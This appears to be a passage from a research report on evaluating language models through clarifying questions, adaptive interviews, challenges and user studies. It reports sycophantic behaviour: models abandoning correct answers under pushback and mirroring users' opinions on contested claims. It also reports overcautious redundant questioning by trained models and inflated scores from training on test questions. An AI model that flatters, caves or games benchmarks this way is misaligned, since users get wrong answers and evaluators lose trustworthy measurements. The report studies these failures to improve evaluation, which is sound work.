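CLAMBER's results are also old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. Most had disappeared or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. CLAMBER's scores are twice that age, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

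QuestBench, published by Li, Kim and Wang in 2025, is easier to mark. Each problem lacks one piece of information, and the model has to choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. In a version of the earlier pencil problem, a user might say that Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils and gives 5 pencils away, then ask how many are left. The right choice would be "How many pencils are in each box?" Because the list includes the right question, QuestBench doesn't test whether the model could think of it unaided.

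### AskBench

AskBench tests how a model handles an unclear request over a whole conversation. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built its 800 items from four existing benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. For half the items, a language model removed or blurred details. In one question about a patient's heart, it removed his age, his medical history and the fact that his chest pain was sudden. For the other half, the language model added false claims, stated with confidence. Each item has a list of checkpoints, which are the details the tested model should ask for or the claims it should correct.

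The test then runs as follows:

1. The tested model replies to the altered question.
2. An LLM judge decides whether the reply is a clarifying question or a final answer.
3. If it is a question, the judge plays the user and reveals only what the model asked for. (In some other tests, the user reveals instructions piece by piece whether or not the model asks.)
4. The model must give a final answer by the third turn, and the judge marks it against the answer to the original question.

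AskBench reports accuracy, coverage and redundant asking. Coverage is the share of conversations in which the model dealt with every checkpoint before answering. Redundant asking is the share in which it asked at least one more question after dealing with them all. Zhao and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained two versions of Qwen, one on questions with missing details and one on questions with false claims.

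Results for missing details:

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Redundant asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |

Results for false claims:

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Redundant asking |
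|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 74.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 60.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen trained on missing details | 62.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen trained on false claims | 54.8% | 89.4% | 46.3% |

Skill at asking for missing details seems partly separate from skill at answering clear questions. On the four original benchmarks, Gemini averaged about 93% and the Qwen model trained on questions with missing details averaged about 74%, but Qwen did better than Gemini when details were missing. The comparison favours Qwen, though, because its training used the same kind of altered question and the same judge as the test.

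Many of the missing details may not have been necessary. Gemini obtained all of them in only 12.4% of conversations but gave the right answer in 56.7%, so in at least 44% of conversations it was right without having every detail. It may have guessed, or worked out the answer from the information it had. It may also have recognised the original question from its training data, since all four source benchmarks are public.

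AskBench counts a question as redundant only if the model has already dealt with every checkpoint. Irrelevant questions asked earlier don't count, and Gemini's 0.0% on missing details partly reflects its low coverage. On false claims, the Qwen model trained for them asked a redundant question in about half of the conversations where it had dealt with every checkpoint (46.3 / 89.4). Gemini did so in about 3% of such conversations.

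Training also made Qwen less likely to answer clear requests directly. On IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks, the original Qwen answered all the clear ones directly. The version trained on missing details did so for 62.5% of them, and the version trained on false claims for 50.0%. These percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been as few as eight clear tasks.

The marking rule can change AskBench scores greatly. A stricter version allows two turns, and the model must only ask in the first and only answer in the second. Gemini answered on the first turn in 387 of 400 conversations, so its accuracy on false claims fell from 84.0% to 1.0%, although its coverage hardly changed. The Qwen model trained on false claims scored 26.0%. Zhao and colleagues describe this version as a stress test rather than a model of normal conversation.

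### Do ambiguous questions reduce bias?

If the target domain is what people ask an assistant, ambiguous questions can reduce bias, but only if their share of the benchmark is close to their share of users' requests. Suppose 20% of users' requests are ambiguous, and a model handles 90% of the clear requests well and 40% of the ambiguous ones. Its score on the target domain is 80%. It would score 90% on a benchmark with only clear questions, which is 10 points too high, and 65% on one where half the questions are ambiguous, which is 15 points too low.

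No one has a good estimate of the right proportion of ambiguous questions. AmbigQA's figure of more than half is probably too high for this purpose, because it includes distinctions that many users wouldn't care about, such as the 12 days between a film's premiere and its release. CLAMBER and AskBench use proportions chosen for convenience in testing, not to match what users ask.

If a benchmark is meant to measure knowledge of a subject such as physics, ambiguous questions can add bias. A model that knows less physics but asks more clarifying questions could outscore one that knows more. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting results on clear and ambiguous questions separately.

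Ambiguous questions can also reward needless asking. If a benchmark contains only unclear questions and gives credit for any request for clarification, a model that always asks gets full marks. Including clear questions prevents this, but the evaluator still has to decide how much a question costs the user. Suppose a reply that fits the user's intended reading is worth 1, and having to answer a clarifying question first costs *c*. If the most likely reading has probability *p*, answering at once is worth *p* on average and asking first is worth 1 − *c*. Asking is better when *p* < 1 − *c*. If 80% of people who ask about the film mean the general release, a model should ask when *c* is 0.1 but answer when *c* is 0.3. (Giving both dates would be better still, but that isn't practical when there are many readings.)

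AskBench reports redundant questions separately from accuracy, so it doesn't set a penalty for them. Even a tiny penalty can change which model scores higher. Of the two trained versions of Qwen, the one trained on false claims was 0.2 points more accurate on questions with missing details, but the share of its conversations with redundant questions was 11.1 points higher. If each of those conversations lost just 2% of the credit for a right answer, the other version would score higher.

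## What do follow-up questions reveal that a first answer does not?

In AskBench, the tested model decides whether to ask a question. An evaluator can also ask follow-up questions, as a teacher does in an oral exam. A student who answers "Mercury" to the planet question may understand orbits or may have memorized a list. Asking why Mercury takes less time than Venus to orbit the Sun helps the teacher tell which. The evaluator can also point out a mistake to see whether the model corrects it, or challenge a correct answer to see whether the model keeps it. These follow-ups measure different things, so a single score for a whole conversation can be hard to interpret.

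### Fixed and adaptive follow-ups

MT-Bench (2023) has 80 tasks in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a second question written in advance. Every model gets the same second question, which makes models easy to compare, but the question may not fit a model's first answer. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the first question asks for four headlines and the second asks for changes to option 2. A DeepSeek model answered the first with irrelevant code, so there was no headline to change.

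In adaptive follow-ups, the interviewer, usually another language model, reads the answer before writing the next question. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write new second questions for MT-Bench's tasks. When it interviewed another copy of GPT-4o, 54 of its 80 questions depended on the first answer, compared with 27 of MT-Bench's own. When it interviewed a weaker Qwen model, 44 did. The new questions fitted the answers better, but the two models were asked different questions.

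### An interview, step by step

The full procedure in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, which Kim and colleagues revised in 2025, has five steps:

1. **Change the question.** The interviewer alters a benchmark question so that a memorised answer won't work. In one mathematics problem, a two-pound cake needs 1.5 cups of flour, and the model has to say how much two five-pound cakes need. The interviewer replaces 1.5 with *y*, so the answer changes from 7.5 to 5*y*.
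2. **Mark the answer.** The interviewer checks the working and the final answer against a reference solution.
3. **Give feedback.** If the answer is wrong, the interviewer hints at the error without giving the solution, and the model tries again.
4. **Ask a follow-up.** After a right answer in mathematics, the interviewer asks the model to justify its reasoning. After a wrong one, it asks about the concept or the reading of the problem that seems to have caused the error.
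5. **Write a report.** This lists scores, common errors with examples, and strengths and weaknesses.

GPT-4o interviewed six models on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The table shows accuracy for four of them.

| Model | Original questions | Altered, first try | Second try | Third try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.553 | 0.444 | 0.566 | 0.636 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7b | 0.454 | 0.303 | 0.429 | 0.483 |
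| Llama-3.1-70b | 0.398 | 0.254 | 0.436 | 0.552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.162 | 0.082 | 0.236 | 0.346 |

The drop between the first two columns is a poor estimate of memorisation, partly because interview scores also depended on the working. GPT-3.5 reached the right answer through faulty working on 3% of the test. Some of the altered problems were also probably harder than the originals, or faulty.

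Scores can only rise between tries, because the interviewer asks for another try only after a wrong answer. Llama overtook Qwen on the second try, which a test with one answer per question could not have shown. GPT-3.5 gained more points than GPT-4o (26.4 versus 19.2), but it had more wrong answers to correct. By the third try, GPT-4o had corrected 35% of its wrong answers, compared with 29% for GPT-3.5. Both models might have corrected some of these answers by trying again without feedback.

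### Can a model that memorised the answers discuss them?

Kim and colleagues also trained two small models, OLMoE and Zephyr-7b, on the MATH test questions. When trained only on these questions, OLMoE scored 84% on the originals and 8% on the altered versions, and Zephyr scored 61% and 10%. Models that had not seen the test scored 6–10% on the originals and 1–6% on the altered versions. Altering the questions therefore removed most of the advantage gained from training on the test, but the experiment covered only the first step of the interview, not the follow-ups.

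*KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests a model through a conversation that starts with a benchmark question and the model's answer. In each of up to five rounds, a second model, the interactor, reads the conversation so far and asks a question about related knowledge. A third model, the evaluator, scores each reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness. It can end the conversation early if a reply is empty or far off the subject. Reply *i* of *n* has a weight of e^(−*i*/*n*), so in a five-round conversation the first reply counts about 2.2 times as much as the last.

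Yu and colleagues contaminated Llama 2 7B with the test questions of ARC-Challenge and used GPT-4 as both interactor and evaluator.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | ARC-Challenge | KIEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat training | 52.8% | 66.3 |
| Test questions added to chat training | 69.8% | 56.1 |
| Test questions added to earlier training | 76.8% | 51.2 |
| Meta's own chat version | 57.8% | 77.9 |

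The KIEval paper concludes that training on the test improved recall of its answers but not understanding. The last row is a reason to treat that conclusion with caution. Meta's version scored only 5 points higher than the ordinary version on ARC-Challenge, but 11.6 points higher on KIEval. KIEval evidently measures conversational skill as well as knowledge, and training on test questions may have damaged that skill. The contaminated models' replies were also less relevant and less concise.

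When a model scores well on a benchmark but does poorly in a conversation about the same subject, the mismatch is a useful warning. Yi-6B scored 71.5% on the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, far above GPT-3.5's 50.8%, but in KIEval's conversations on the same subject matter, Yi-6B scored 55.6 and GPT-3.5 scored 83.3. Yu and colleagues suspect contamination, though weak conversational training could produce the same pattern.

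MT-Bench's fixed follow-ups did not reveal when a model had been trained on the benchmark's questions. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on those questions with GPT-4's replies, its MT-Bench score rose from 3.96 to 5.75 out of 10, while its KIEval score fell from 62.6 to 57.5.

### Interviews that move beyond one question

In *JudgeAgent*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) criticise the two earlier methods for building each conversation around a single question and relying on what the interviewer already knows. Their interviewer, GPT-4.1, starts with three benchmark questions, then writes new ones for up to three rounds, using linked passages from a collection of texts on the subject.

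A right answer earns 1 point on an easy question, 1.5 on a medium one and 2 on a hard one. The next question is easy if the model's average score so far is 0.5 or less, medium if it is above 0.5 but no more than 1, and hard if it is above 1. A model that answers two of three medium questions correctly averages 1 and gets another medium question. If it answers all three correctly, it averages 1.5 and gets a hard question.

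Finally, GPT-4.1 writes suggestions that should not contain the answers, and the tested model answers the original questions again. On the medical benchmark MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 91.0% to 94.6%, GPT-4.1 from 85.0% to 92.4%, and the free model GLM4-Flash from 80.1% to 92.8%. Shi and colleagues take such gains as evidence that the interviews revealed real gaps in knowledge. But GLM4-Flash began 4.9 points behind GPT-4.1, which wrote the suggestions, and ended 0.4 points ahead. The second score therefore probably depends on the content of the suggestions as well as the model's knowledge.

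### Challenging an answer

A challenge such as "Are you sure?" adds no information about the subject. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They then replied to each first answer in two separate conversations, with "Are you sure?" in one and "You are wrong!" in the other. They challenged right and wrong answers alike, so a challenge was not evidence that an answer was wrong. The table shows the number of correct answers.

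| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost level on their first answers, but their ranking then depended on the follow-up. Claude led by 65 questions after "Are you sure?", while GPT-5.2 led by 65 after "You are wrong!". Each model had already solved about two-thirds of the problems, so the large losses after a challenge mostly measure how firmly it keeps its answers under pressure.

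Saadat and Nemzer's summary score gives a model two points for each question it answers correctly both times and one point for each it answers correctly only once, then scales the total to a maximum of 100. This equals the average of the two accuracy percentages, so it doesn't show how often the model changed its answers. GPT-5.2 scored 50 when the follow-up was "Are you sure?", and a model that got half the questions right and never changed an answer would also score 50.

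It is more informative to report two rates, as Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, does. The cave rate, *k*, is the share of right answers that the model abandons, and the correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong answers that it fixes. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 correct answers (54%) and corrected 6 of its 67 wrong ones (9%). A challenge raises accuracy only when the share of first answers that are correct is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* is the share of correct answers abandoned. At GPT-5.2's rates, that threshold is about 14%.

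The effect of a challenge also depends on how much the model can write before its final answer. Lee challenged the answers of four open models with at most 8 billion parameters. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens before its final answer, it fixed 12% of its wrong MMLU answers, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. With 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A tight limit can therefore make a challenge look harmful mainly because it keeps the model from finding its own mistakes.

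A challenge can also include an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to 2,052 MMLU questions. If a model answered a question correctly in a new conversation, it was then given one of its own arguments for a wrong answer, with no sign that a user disagreed. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. Telling GPT-5.1 that it had written the argument raised the share it abandoned to 30.4%.

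These rates cover only answers that were right at first, so a model that ignored every argument would get the best result. To distinguish good judgment from stubbornness, an evaluator would also need to give the model good arguments against its wrong answers.

### Opinions that a single question misses

Follow-ups can change the result even on contested topics, where there may be no answer key. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese, on topics such as abortion, a wealth tax and vaccines. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user for five turns. In some conversations, this user asked for the model's opinion with growing insistence. In others, it argued about the claim without asking for the model's opinion. The user was neutral, for the claim or against it. A judge model then classified the last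 reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal.

Nogueira and colleagues had the judge classify every turn in a sample of 300 conversations. Of the 289 conversations with usable results, only 31.5% kept the same classification throughout. When asked directly, models typically began by declining to give an opinion, but by the fourth turn with a neutral user, they took a side in 96% of cases. A survey with only one question would have recorded many of them as neutral.

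The model may have given some of these opinions because the simulated user was by then demanding that it pick a side. Comparing its answers to the three users helps distinguish steady positions from mirroring. A model has a steady position on a claim if it takes the same side with at least two of the users and never takes the other side. It mirrors the user if it agrees with the claim when the user does and disagrees when the user does. The table shows the percentage of claims in each group.

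| Model | Steady, when asked | Steady, in debate | Mirroring, when asked | Mirroring, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 23.7 | 36.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 55.3 | 60.5 | 31.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 21.1 | 55.3 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.6 | 10.5 | 21.1 | 86.8 |

Across all 13 models, the median rate of mirroring was 50.0% when the user asked for an opinion and 78.9% when the user argued. For many claims, then, the model's final position depended on the user, and the follow-ups did not uncover a hidden opinion.

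### Why adaptive follow-ups are hard to score

Adaptive follow-ups give each model a different test. If a strong model gets harder follow-ups, it may score no higher than a weak one. Fluid Benchmarking handles this by using questions whose difficulty is already known from other models' answers, but nobody has measured the difficulty of a question that an interviewer has just written. JudgeAgent's easy, medium and hard levels come from instructions to GPT-4.1, not from models' answers.

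The results also depend on the interviewer's ability. In debates where a model already had a position, Nogueira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, as the interviewer, persuaded it to change that position in 71.0% of cases, compared with 58.6% for the smaller model Sabiazinho-4.

Feedback can help a model find the answer even without a hint. If the interviewer responds only to wrong answers, any response rules out the option the model just chose. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random and never repeats a rejected option has a 25% chance of being right on the first try, 50% within two tries and 75% within three.

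LLM interviewers also make mistakes. When Kim and colleagues checked GPT-4o's work by hand, they accepted 89.5% of its altered questions, 85.8% of its feedback and 93.8% of its follow-ups. Sometimes it criticised correct work or required the reference solution when another method was valid. If errors at the three stages were independent, only about 72% of interviews with one of each would be free of mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker interviewer, gave acceptable feedback only 58.1% of the time. An LLM judge is also sensitive to how its instructions are worded.

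Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's errors tended to fall in the same conversations. They had expected the share of interviews with correct feedback throughout to drop by about 18% by the third turn, but it dropped by only 4%. This leaves more conversations free of errors, but it also shows that turns in one conversation are not independent. If results from the same conversation have an average correlation of *ρ*, then *n* conversations of *m* turns are worth about

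*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent results. With *ρ* = 0.5, 500 conversations of four turns yield 2,000 marks but are worth only 800.

Small differences early in a conversation can also grow. Kim and colleagues present interviews as a way to reduce variation between runs, but their results are mixed. Over five runs on MATH, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 3.6 points on the first try to 5.8 on the third. On the harder problems, it rose from 5.3 to 12.8. On DepthQA, a set of science questions where most models' scores were approaching 100%, it fell from 2.4 to 1.2.

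In the opinion study, repeating a conversation with the same settings gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time. Classifying a model's position on one claim takes three conversations. If their verdicts varied independently, repeating all three would give the same three verdicts only about half the time, although some changes would not affect the classification. The averages over 38 claims are more dependable than the result for any single claim.

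### Making follow-ups comparable

One remedy is a fixed follow-up tree. Experts write a follow-up in advance for each likely answer. For the planet question, a model that answers "Mercury" might have to explain why Venus takes longer, while one that answers "Venus" might have to say which planet is closest to the Sun. All models on the same branch get the same question, so evaluators can check it and measure its difficulty. Saadat and Nemzer's challenges are a very simple version of such a tree. But a tree can't cover every unexpected answer, and developers can train models on it once it is public, as they can with MT-Bench.

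*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark that tests whether a model keeps following instructions as a user changes topics and adds, alters or drops requirements. A program scripts the content of each request and tracks which requirements apply, while a language model varies only the wording. Simple rules can check nine of the 12 groups of requirements, and an LLM judge checks the other three. Jia and colleagues used three models to word the requests, to avoid favouring models from one family.

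An EvolIF conversation ends after three failures in a row. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement in 14.1 of them, compared with 16.4 and 11.4 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. A model that lasts longer faces more late turns, so comparing the percentage of successful turns over whole conversations can be unfair to the better model. Comparing all models over the same early turns would avoid this.

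When follow-ups have to adapt to earlier answers, an evaluator can use several interviewers and repeat each conversation. Nogueira and colleagues ran 300 combinations of topic, model and user position with eight different models playing the user. Any two of these interviewers led to the same verdict about 73% of the time, not much less than the 79.1% when the same interviewer repeated the conversation. Most of the disagreement therefore came from chance in the conversation, so repeating conversations is at least as important as using different interviewers.

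Evaluators should also report first answers separately, because every model answers the same first question without help. They can then report how many right answers the model abandoned and how many wrong ones it fixed. To measure how much the feedback contributed, they can respond to some wrong answers with only a plain request to try again. For GPT-5.2 after "Are you sure?", such a report would list 133 answers that were right at first, 72 of them later abandoned, and 6 wrong answers fixed, instead of a single robustness score of 50.

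## Do single-question scores predict how models do in conversation?

An automatic interviewer asks follow-ups to test a model, whereas ordinary users just want an answer and often begin with an incomplete request. To learn whether a benchmark score predicts how well these users will do, researchers need results for the same questions asked both in the benchmark and by users in conversation.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected such results for 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They used only questions that had passed both the MMLU-Redux check for errors and their own check.

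The main study recruited 650 people online. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Some went straight to the chatbot, while others first tried the same question alone. Participants could write whatever they liked to the chatbot but could not copy and paste the question. They earned 10 cents for each right answer.

Chang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the user alone, the user with the model, and the model alone. They tested the model alone in two formats. In the letter-only test, it had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text test, it received the question and options without further instructions, and GPT-4o extracted its choice from the reply. Each model answered each question 50 times in each format. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. Its third column covers participants who went straight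 to the chatbot.

| Subject | User alone | User with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone, free text | GPT-4o alone, letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 92% | 99% | 74% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 70% | 85% | 49% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 52% | 73% | 44% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 84% | 97% | 96% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 79% | 72% | 80% |

GPT-4o helped people a lot in mathematics and physics, but they still did worse with it than the model did alone. Across both models and all five subjects, the letter-only score differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 points, and the free-text score differed by 10. Letting the model write a normal reply therefore removed about half of the usual benchmark format's error, even with no user involved.

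The model's free-text accuracy also poorly predicted users' accuracy on individual questions. Users with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. Part of that imbalance is unavoidable, because on questions the model always gets right, users can't do better, and a single mistake by one user makes their accuracy lower. With Llama, users did worse on 39% of questions and better on 44%. Across questions, the correlation between the model's free-text accuracy and users' accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been at least 0.88 if the two had differed only by chance.

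Only 34% of the conversations mirrored the benchmark, meaning that the user more or less repeated the question, the model answered it, and the user submitted that answer. The share would probably have been higher if participants had been able to paste the question. Chang and colleagues blocked pasting because people usually have their own questions in their heads rather than on the screen.

They also looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user chose another. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In most of the conversations, the user's first real message was not a close rewording of the question, and it often left out something essential. The main problem was therefore the information the model received.

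The apparent gap between the models also depended on the test. GPT-4o led Llama by an average of 25 points when the models worked alone. When people used the models, its lead was 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who had tried the question first.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could be relevant.

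The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants had to pick a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

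| Model | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one while talking with a participant | Participant names one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The table shows that relevant conditions were missed at two stages. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but about 69% of the time in conversation. When a model did name one in conversation, participants left it out of their answers roughly half the time or more. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message gave only part of the necessary information in 16 of them. The missing details came up later in seven of those 16.

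Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. The marking rule doesn't penalise wrong conditions, so it favours longer lists. If the models named more conditions than participants did, that would explain part of the gap between their scores.

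The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time on average, and participants using them were right less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as the chatbot groups at choosing a course of action and significantly better at naming conditions. Comparing the models alone with unaided people would have suggested a large benefit that participants did not get.

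Scores on MedQA, the usual medical benchmark, predicted participants' results no better. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. The questions come from medical licensing exams, and the models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a benchmark score above 80% corresponded to a participant score below 20%.

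The trial ran between August and October 2024, so its percentages are weak evidence about chatbots in late 2026. Its comparison of the tests will probably stay valid for longer, because even a stronger model depends on what users tell it and which of its suggestions they accept.

### One instruction, split over several turns

In both studies, real users changed the wording, left things out and made the final decision, so isolating the effect of giving a model information a little at a time requires a more artificial test. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks.

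They split each instruction into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to calculate how long he will take to reach 60. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Other pieces give his speed, his target and the rate of melting.

The test then works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, sends the first piece to the tested model.
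2. If the model's reply contains an answer, a program extracts and marks it.
3. The simulated user reveals at most one more piece, choosing the one that best fits the conversation.
4. The conversation ends when the model gives a right answer or the pieces run out.

A model given Jay's speed and target before it is told about the melting might answer three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour. An early mistake doesn't in itself lower the score. As Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper, a conversation gets the score of its best answer, so the model has more chances than it has with a single question.

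As a control, the researchers also listed all the pieces in one message, so the model saw the new wording but didn't have to wait for information. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
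| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands for other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across 15 models, scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms when the pieces of a question arrived over several turns, so a score of 80 would become about 49. Rewording explains little of this drop, because scores averaged 95.1% of the original when models got all the pieces at once.

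Models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept relying on them. A further experiment on four of the tasks supports this explanation. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the original instruction and 59.1 with the pieces spread over several turns. When the simulated user repeated every piece in a final message, the average rose to 76.6, which was still 16 points lower than without the earlier conversation.

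Laban and colleagues ran each test ten times to divide the drop into lost ability and lost reliability. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, which is close to its best result, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by an average of 16%, and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able.

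That conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. In four of the six tasks, each answer scores 100 if right and 0 if wrong. If a model succeeds in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it succeeds in only six, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. The whole loss would count as unreliability even if the model had become worse at combining information. The measures do show that the models could still solve most of the split tasks on some attempts.

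Lowering the temperature helped little. With the temperature at zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, unreliability was 2.8 points for the original instructions and 29.7 points for the split ones. Small early differences can grow, as they can in automated interviews.

### Are newer models better at this?

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the 33% as the drop relative to giving models all the pieces at once, and the old drop measured that way was about 36%.

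*Found in Conversation* (2026) also found drops of at least 31%, but its training method recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. Training therefore seems able to fix much of the problem, at least on tasks split in this way.

How well single-question performance carries over to conversation varies between systems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Some lost accuracy as soon as the question became a set of conversational clues, and others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-question performance.

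Questions from real patients give a less artificial test. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score from an LLM judge fell from 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions to 59.0 on their next ones. GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops may not come entirely from the conversation, because patients' later questions may be harder than their first ones. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same task in both tests.

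### Turning interactive tasks into fixed questions

The studies above made conversations from questions, but *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) started with conversations. This benchmark, which Meta released in October 2026, uses a simulated building to test assistants for devices such as smart glasses. The assistant sees what the user sees but can only give advice. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the user and carries out the advice. In one task, the user is about to leave home with the fridge and a window open, and the assistant has to remember this and warn them. At the end of the task, a program checks whether everything is in the right state.

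The researchers then made a fixed question from each of the 120 tasks. They stopped the recording just before the assistant had to respond, showed the model the images up to that point, and asked about them. An LLM judge compared the reply with a reference answer. Averaging the results of the six kinds of task gives these scores:

| Model | Fixed questions | Interactive tasks | Difference in points |
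|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.7% | 41.7% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 30.8% | 27.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 58.3% | 31.7% | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% | 30.0% | 27.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2% | 33.3% | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 20.8% | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 20.0% | 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 28.3% | 10.8 |

All eight models scored higher on the fixed questions, by an average of 24 points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the fixed version inflates scores. The gap depended on what the question left out. On tasks that needed a single decision, such as choosing the cheaper supplier, the models averaged 65% on fixed questions and 61% in interaction, though Fable 5.1 scored higher in interaction (85% against 70%).

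On tasks that required a warning, the averages were 68% for fixed questions and 28% for the interactive task. A fixed question asks whether the assistant should stop the user, which already suggests that something may be wrong. In the interactive task, the assistant has to notice the problem unprompted, speak at the right moment and make sure the user fixes it.

Many fixed questions also test only one step of a long task. If a model has a 75% chance of getting each of five steps right and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish the whole task only 24% of the time. This gap would be large even if interaction made no step harder. The gap is good evidence against using the fixed score to predict how often a model finishes tasks, but it doesn't measure how much interaction itself lowers performance.

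### What can the gap mean?

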